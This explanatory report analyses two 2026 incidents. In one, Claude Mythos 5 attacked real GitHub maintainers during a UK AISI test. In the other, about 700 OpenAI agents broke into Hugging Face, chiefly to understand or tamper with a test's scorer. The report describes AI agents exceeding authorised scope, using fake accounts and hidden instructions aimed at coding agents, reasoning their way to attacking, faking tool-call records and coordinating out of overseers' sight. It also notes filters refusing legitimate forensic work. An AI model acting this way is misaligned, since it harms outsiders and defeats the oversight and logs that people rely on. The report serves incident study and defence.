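Business customers objected to the policy because it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed away from it in September, a month after OpenAI announced a system for monitoring safety without retaining customers' text. Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring can still read it. The company planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers a temporary exemption from storage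 for internal applications. For other customers, the 30-day rule still applied to Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

Keeping the data with each customer protects it from Anthropic's staff but may make accounts at different companies harder to review together. A monitor inside one company's cloud can compare that company's accounts. It would have to send out some information about what it has read, such as the names of targets, to find that the same attacker is using accounts elsewhere.

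## The UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute attacked outsiders without being asked, unlike the agent in the 2025 espionage campaign, which people used to carry out their own plan. The institute discovered the attacks from its network traffic and reconstructed them from transcripts. It could not tell from either record whether the main agent had understood that its targets were real people, so its researchers later replayed the run with some of the facts changed.

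The UK AI Security Institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and retrieve a hidden string. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed open internet access so that agents could download tools. It found that an agent acted against real people or organisations in ten runs, and it counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes at length, gives the same totals for runs and actions. Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not separate incidents.

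### The alert and the first hour

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had opened a malicious pull request on a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

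Network telemetry detected the attack first because the institute had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran, while its general security monitoring did not depend on anyone reading a transcript. The incident is therefore poor evidence that telemetry is better at detecting such behaviour. The institute thinks a purpose-built monitor could have flagged or blocked the attack sooner.

The alert also depended on how the agent connected. Agents were allowed to use the internet, so a direct connection to GitHub would probably have looked like an ordinary download, but this agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Tor traffic from a test machine is presumably rare, so an alert for it is much less vulnerable to the base-rate problem.

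Even so, the alert came late. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the timeline Willison describes for the main run covers 34.5 hours. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), that run ended only when the model reached its token limit. If so, the quick response did not stop the worst run, though it stopped others.

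Over the following days, the institute reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. It then scanned about 40,000 transcripts from older evaluations, which contained close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic had run a larger search of this kind after four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during security tests. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding all four is compatible with a recall as low as 40 percent.

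### What the transcripts added

In the main run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted ways into the range and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, and it searched GitHub for words that matched the theme of the exercise. It found a repository unrelated to the test. The agent created an account, posted a bug report with hidden instructions for coding agents, and opened a pull request titled "Fix crash by adding fallback" that contained malicious code.

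A member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment and warned on GitHub that it was malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and used a second account to vouch for the code. Its summarised reasoning included a plan to post the endorsement a few minutes after the denial, so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also emailed both maintainers under invented names, but they never accepted the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

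The GitHub page showed only two users disagreeing with a third about a code change. The transcript showed that one agent had written for both accounts, and its plan about timing leaves little doubt that it meant to mislead the maintainers. It was much less clear whether the agent believed the maintainers were real. The agent called them "personas" and said they were simulated, and in August the institute described the evidence on this point as mixed.

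Some summaries of the agent's reasoning contained refusals to continue, although the agent went on attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues, the institute's researchers who later replayed the run, think these refusals came from the model that summarises the reasoning. In their experiments, between 15 and 45 percent of transcripts with summarised reasoning contained such refusals, depending on the agent's model. A reviewer could easily mistake them for the agent's own reluctance.

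Reading each run separately could also hide connections between runs. In public messages on GitHub, one agent offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts.

In some runs, the institute's instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution out of bounds. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs with correct instructions, so the error does not fully explain the behaviour.

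### Replaying the run with different facts

The reason for an attack affects which safeguards would prevent the next one. Anthropic distinguishes a model that fails to recognise harm from one that recognises it and proceeds anyway. To tell them apart, its researchers consider what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in similar runs.

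The incident transcript records only one run, in which the agent stated that the maintainers were simulated and attacked them. The false belief may have led to the attack, or the agent may have adopted it as an excuse. Rereading the transcript can't settle which, because both explanations fit the text. Researchers can replay the incident, change what the agent knows, and test whether it still attacks.

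Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used compaction, a normal feature of long tasks. When a transcript grows too long for the model to read, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent continues from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.

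The agent's own summary was already misleading. It described real people as "personas" and used the word "sim", so a guess from earlier in the run had become a fact for the rest of it. The researchers first replaced these words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as:

- The agent was on the live public internet.
- The maintainer's account had existed long before the exercise.
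- The maintainers were not among the authorised targets.
- The attack would affect real people.
- Nothing in the test network used the project's software, so the attack would not lead to the hidden string.

The model could continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A second model without internet access supplied realistic tool results, so no command reached a real system. The nine conditions had 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications, with 25 runs in each. The researchers varied which clarifications they used. In a separate test, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

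The clarifications made no measurable difference to Mythos 5's attack rate. The model continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with an instruction to undo what the agent had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The effect of an added piece of text is the difference between two attack rates:

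$$\Delta=P(\text{attack}\mid\text{text absent})-P(\text{attack}\mid\text{text present})$$

Δ is about 0 for the 16 clarifications and 1.00 − 0.12 = 0.88 for the explicit prohibition added on top of them. Mythos 5's behaviour therefore depended heavily on whether it was given an explicit prohibition, and very little on information about who the target was. With 25 runs per condition, the true rate could be as low as about 86 percent under all 16 clarifications, and anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent with the prohibition added.

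"Continued" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting or completing one, so Mythos 5 did not necessarily deliver malicious code in all 25 runs. The agent had already posted the bug report with hidden instructions, and the edited summaries still listed the malicious pull request among the next steps. The test therefore measured whether new information would make the model abandon a plan already under way, not whether it would have chosen this target if it had known the same facts from the start. XenoSpectrum's account of the investigations reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

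An attack rate near 100 percent also makes small effects hard to detect. A clarification might have made the model somewhat more hesitant without changing its final action.

### What the model said when asked

After about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it continued the task from a summary with the same information, it attacked. The summary contained enough for the model to reach the right answer when asked, so ignorance does not explain the attack.

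At least two explanations remain. Mythos 5 may have recognised the harm during the task and given it too little weight, or it may have persuaded itself that there was no harm. Järviniemi and colleagues favour the second, which they call "motivated reasoning". In one test, they asked the model about the maintainer after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The further the attack had gone, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated.

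New evidence does not seem to have caused this change. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge whether the tool results in each run supported a connection between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, no evidence in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

The model's arguments were also poor. The researchers listed 15 types of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each occurred when they asked the model whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90 percent of Mythos 5's responses, was that the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant. Another argument was circular: the exercise had to have a solution, so the only route the agent had found must be the intended one.

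All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack. That pattern fits motivated reasoning better than random error. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real when they drew up the list, and people tend to be more lenient with a weak argument for a true conclusion. The researchers also used Opus 5 to classify all the responses, including its own.

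Like Mythos 5, other models showed a discrepancy between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The size of the discrepancy depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the discrepancy was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

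These findings are a problem for monitors that read reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm, and that reasoning often came with a claim that the target was simulated. A monitor that accepts this claim will let the attack through. Anthropic similarly concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour in one of its own incidents with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning justified it.

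### The same outcome for different reasons

The replay covered only one target, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a security exercise with a permitted target and a summary of its failed attempts so far. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main obstacle stated in its reasoning.

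| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
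| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate of delivered attacks, but their reasoning suggests that they are not equally safe. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked impractical, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it filled its context window before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

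### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic and the institute both published their analyses on 23 October, after sharing findings and giving a small number of researchers on both sides access to the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

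Anthropic also examined the other eight runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and that in five it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. In other cases Mythos 5 published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. Anthropic considered the main run about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. It thought the main run strayed somewhat less from the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

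Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer Claude models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they detected that their conduct was being tested.

The institute's caution seems justified. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so their low attack rate is weak evidence of what they would do when they suspect nothing. Better training could still account for part of the improvement, but separating its effect from that of suspicion would require scenarios that the newer models can't recognise as tests.

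Suspicion can also make a model more likely to attack, because a model that believes its tools are fake may think nobody can come to harm. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate is hard to apply to real systems. The researchers left Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of simulated tools in only 9 percent of the replays examined for it, so its results are less likely to have this problem.

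An agent's statement that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it would behave better elsewhere. Mythos 5 made that statement in July while writing to real people, and OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

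The researchers are less sure of their explanation for the motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no access to information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. All their experiments involved security exercises, in which the task is to attack something, so the rates may not apply to other work. The institute is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

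## The Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed from server and sandbox logs

The UK AI Security Institute had the transcripts of the agents it investigated. In the same month, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no transcripts and had to work out what had happened from commands and server logs. At first it did not know whose agents they were or what instructions they had, and it never saw their reasoning while it was investigating.

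The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test. The agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally. On 8 July, they began using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then took over a code-testing service that a customer had put on the cloud platform Modal, and launched further attacks from it. On 11 July, they uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secret keys and later run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

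### An alert with the wrong priority

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, credits AI with detecting the intrusion. The company uses language models to pick out events in its security telemetry that deserve a closer look, and correlating several of these events revealed the intrusion. Events that look innocent separately can be strong evidence together, for example when a server requests cloud credentials and someone then uses them from an unfamiliar address.

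The fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July was less flattering. ZenML's summary, *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), reports that an AI security agent connected the signals, but the system underestimated their severity and did not page the staff on call. noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, instead reports that the signals were not correlated while the attack was running. Both summaries agree that the alerts had too low a priority. This mattered because about two thirds of the recorded actions fell on the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

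### From 17,600 actions to a timeline

The most useful record came from the launchpad. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while shutting down the intrusion, according to a timeline summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The launchpad had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal servers, so commands and results passed through public websites and datasets. As a result, the company's own logs would often have shown an effect without showing where it originated.

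Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The investigators mapped the launchpad's log entries to shell commands and matched these with records from the company's dataset servers and its API, the interface that programs use to access the site. Two events on OpenAI's list suit this kind of matching. Agents uploaded a specially made dataset at 04:35 on 11 July, and a Hugging Face server opened it and returned internal settings at 04:38. If the two events were logged on different machines, a forger would have to alter both logs to falsify the sequence of events.

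The actions form about 6,280 clusters of related actions, with an average of just under three in each. An agent whose command fails often retries it with a small change, and a reader can treat the whole run of retries as one attempt. Reading every cluster would still take more than 100 hours at a minute each. The interactive replay of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* therefore also divides the attack into nine phases, which give the reader somewhere to start.

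Grouping can also hide the successful actions, which a reader most needs to find. Most of the actions failed, and the few that worked were scattered among them. Suppose a cluster contains 40 attempts to use a stolen key, and only one succeeded. The label "tried a stolen key on internal servers" is accurate but omits the break-in. A cluster's label should include the number of successes and failures, which ordinary software can often count from the servers' replies.

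Some of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed their data, scrambled it with a key and split it into pieces. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25 percent of the secrets (passwords and keys) that the investigators recovered after working out the scrambling key. A company that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search would have left the other three quarters usable. The simple search may have found less than 25 percent of all the secrets, since nobody knows how many the second search missed.

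Hugging Face used language models for much of this work, running analysis agents over the whole action log to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. It estimates that this took hours, and that the usual methods would have taken days. Its disclosure doesn't include an error rate. Decoding is fairly easy to check because a wrong key produces nonsense, but deciding that an action was a decoy requires a judgement about its purpose.

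In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation, used public information to check part of this reconstruction. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links on a link-shortening site, each of which led to the next. The investigators followed these chains and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings and said they duplicated material it already had. Its logs had shown what the agents took but not every place they left copies, and it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for over two months and contained some of its keys. It had revoked those keys in July.

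### Models that refused the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

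The filters had the same difficulty as a reviewer of the atlas backup, because a victim and an attacker can send the same request to decode malicious code. A provider could tell them apart by verifying security teams in advance. Hugging Face advises companies to test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it, but it does not argue against safety filters. A small company may lack the hardware to run such a model.

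### What the logs could settle

The logs were good evidence for the order of events, often to the minute, and for some of the damage. They also showed which credentials the agents had touched. According to noze, the agents read an internal database but never wrote to it, and network flow records ruled out bulk copying from it. Findings that something did not happen are reliable only if the logs would have recorded it. Hugging Face checked its published software without relying on activity logs, by comparing the files' fingerprints with the expected ones, and found that they matched.

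Hugging Face reviewed its code repositories and found no unauthorised changes or branches. OpenAI later reported that the agents had modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, and that the branch no longer existed and had not been merged. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained afterwards.

Hugging Face also softened a claim about five datasets, which held the only customer content it says the agents accessed. An earlier version of the timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, stated that these datasets held solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. The later version, quoted by Schneier on Security, says only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions. A server can log access to a dataset directly, but Hugging Face had to infer that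 the datasets were relevant to the agents' task.

### What Hugging Face had to infer

On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. The answer came four days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its response. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory, which became strong evidence of who was responsible once the two companies compared records.

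Hugging Face described the attacker as one autonomous agent working through many short-lived sandboxes. This was a reasonable reading of the logs, because each sandbox started from nothing, yet the attacker kept recovering its tools and communication channels. According to OpenAI's report, however, agents in separate test runs were leaving tools and stolen credentials for one another on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. To anyone who could not read the board, a new agent with the same tools looked like the old one coming back. Clustering actions by similarity would not have corrected the mistake, because several agents reproduced the same techniques and their actions would have been grouped together.

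The motive was also an inference, and is labeled as one in the part of the timeline quoted by Schneier on Security. Hugging Face believed that the agent wanted to cheat on its test by stealing the solutions. The agents' targets make a connection with the test very likely, but an agent looking for answers could well search the same datasets as one trying to find out how the test was scored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to the transcripts, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, mainly to understand the scorer.

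Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, pointed out that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Carreira concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Forlini reports. That may be right, but a careful intruder would also have reason to use dry runs, because a dry run can reveal whether a stolen credential would permit an action, and it causes no damage that the owner might notice.

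### What OpenAI had already noticed

OpenAI had received several warnings before it connected its agents to the intrusion. Its technical report describes these:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board in Artifactory and saw forbidden internet access | The report mentions none |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
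| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory under heavy agent traffic | Responders found an unauthorised administrator-level takeover, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the flaw behind it |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The entire intrusion took place between the last two alerts. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. On 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

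OpenAI gives no reason for the advice in June. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so a port sweep is weak evidence of anything worse and may have seemed unremarkable. In July, staff treated the takeover largely as a fault in Artifactory, which they fixed competently and reported to the software's maker. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had found it again in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

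The system's records were also less informative because many test runs shared an Artifactory login, so an entry under that login was not enough to identify the agent responsible. The security tool was also not independent enough of the agents. On 19 July, between the tool's alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials.

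### Changes to logging and escalation

OpenAI is introducing a minimum standard for monitoring access rights, network traffic and administrative actions across its research systems. It is also adding sensors to individual machines and setting tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch. Tripwires suit rare attacks because harmless activity should seldom set them off.

OpenAI has also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, which had concentrated on internal coding, to the training and testing of its most capable models. The monitors check actions as well as reasoning, and OpenAI aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because its investigators found that the models wrote very openly about trying to deceive the test's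 scorer. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

An earlier page would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the tests, and nobody stopped them after the alert in June. Under the new procedure, OpenAI expects the teams that receive a page to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also building software to end a test if nobody answers the page. Pausing a test does much less harm than a break-in at another company, but if harmless runs trigger pages every day, researchers will press for a higher threshold.

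## The Hugging Face intrusion read from the agents' own transcripts

Hugging Face had worked from commands and server logs. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the same intrusion using the agents' transcripts, which included raw reasoning. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

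Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and a copy of the agents' main message board with over 70,000 messages and files. They could read only a small part of this themselves, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of model time that OpenAI provided free. The investigation is therefore also evidence of how well models summarise other agents' records when people can't check most of the work.

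### Three sets of transcripts

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more before they left. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

That way of choosing transcripts missed most of the activity. On a second visit, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and an analysis agent could find the writer of only three of those among the chosen transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the chosen transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. For a third visit, OpenAI searched for every transcript from the test between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board, and found 1,196.

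The larger set changed what the researchers believed had happened. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in a project, but it was part of an agent's name. One agent with PHASEONE in its name had founded the board, and another had given other agents hundreds of assignments. The researchers didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier scan for deception had missed this. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would have contained neither finding.

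### About 700 agents

The transcripts show that about 1,200 agents used the board, each with its own sandbox and task, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which Hugging Face had attributed to a single agent. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. With the third set of transcripts, the researchers could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and so could see how work passed between agents. One agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon, a third agent became the first to run commands on the company's servers, then began assigning work to others.

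The count of 700 agents is approximate. It comes from a scan by GPT-5.6 Sol that also counted preparation, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials, and some agents may have taken part only briefly. Even if the count is far off, more than one agent carried out the attack.

A defender who stops the leader of a group of agents may not stop the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents the analysis had classed as the most important coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but other agents continued until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The transcripts do not show why so many agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but only OpenAI's machine logs could confirm that.

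### Answers the agents already had

Hugging Face had inferred that its attacker wanted to steal the solutions to a test. OpenAI's technical report similarly describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The transcripts suggest that most of the agents had a different main aim.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used to get the string. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

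Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to derive the hidden string for any task. But the paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the string in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string. Not knowing this, they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and they hoped that records held by Hugging Face would show how it worked.

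Analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. They labelled every reason each agent had expressed:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
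| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An analysis agent also chose one primary reason for each. The reason was to understand or reach the scorer in about 60 percent of cases, and to find solutions or other agents' runs in about 30 percent.

The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because 89 of the 100 agents expressed an interest in solutions or in other runs. They differ over which reason came first, and the evidence on that is weak. The researchers had no time to inspect the labels carefully. They also think the two main reasons were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's run to see how the scorer had treated it. If the model wrongly put a third of the agents that mainly wanted solutions or other runs into the scorer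 group, and made no other mistakes, the true split would be 45 to 45. The 100 agents were also not a random sample, so the figures are weak evidence about the agents that started the attack.

The order of events is better evidence for the scorer explanation. The agents had a working method for deriving the strings on 9 July, two days before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. An agent that can already derive its answer has little reason to steal it, unless it also wants to know what a legitimate solution looks like.

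All the labels describe reasons that agents wrote down, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove an action. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which could have led agents to join a group effort without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute tested explanations of this kind by replaying a run with some facts changed. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident.

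### What the agents knew

The reasoning showed more clearly that some of the agents knew Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The researchers checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness but found it often. In the British institute's incident, by contrast, Mythos 5 described its human targets as simulated.

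A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, reasoned that using the key would pose serious ethical risks, and apparently never used it, although it continued with the rest of the attack. For that agent at least, Carreira was right to infer from the logs that the attacker did not want to break things. In another case, an agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied.

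A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the attack or the cheating, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one.

### Tool calls with false records

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, agents had interfered with the system that runs their tool calls. As a result, one or more of the recorded commands in each transcript either did not run or did not produce the recorded output, which a reader would normally assume it did. One transcript records a command to print the word "REAL" and then wait, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and it appeared with no wait. The agent's next reasoning expressed delight that the falsification had worked.

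The agents were trying to get the scorer they imagined to accept a cheat as a legitimate solution. At least 20 percent of the agents wrote about tampering with their transcripts, and some earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50 percent. All the false entries the researchers found were small tests, which a shorter summary by Wijk and colleagues calls "easy-to-notice". The researchers found no agent that had used the method to submit a fake solution or to hide a large part of its activity.

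The count of 96 is a minimum because the scan missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. A careful falsification would also lack an obvious mismatch like the one above. Wijk and colleagues reply that they would expect to have seen attempts of intermediate skill, since there is a large gap between crude tests and tampering that erases all evidence. The argument is reasonable, especially since an agent's preparations for a false entry were visible in its transcript. However, they admit that they did not search the board thoroughly for messages about more successful tampering.

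The false entries have different consequences for each kind of record:

| Record | What the researchers found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | No agent planning to alter its reasoning to fool the scorer | The finding rests on a scan by a model |
| Tool calls and results | False entries in at least 96 transcripts | Subtler ones could have escaped the scan |
| Earlier transcript entries | Attempts to change them, with no success seen by 13 July | Agents took over more of OpenAI's systems after that date |
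| Message board | Attempts to edit or delete messages, with no success seen | OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it |

Oddly, the agents did not disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read there that they were cheating. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the cause may be OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on the chain of thought. A model that has never lost reward for what it writes in its reasoning may not learn to disguise it. If so, the reasoning was reliable because the agents did not expect the scorer to read it.

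In the 96 transcripts, the reasoning also helps to expose the false entries, because the agents wrote openly about what they had done. A reviewer who kept only the commands and outputs would trust them too much. A log of system calls would be better evidence of what ran, provided that the agents could not access the software recording it.

OpenAI's report is hard to reconcile with these findings. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they believe a scoring model would have read transcripts like those. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use a different record, or OpenAI may not have counted small tests. Neither report settles the matter, and the researchers did not see OpenAI's text before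 publication.

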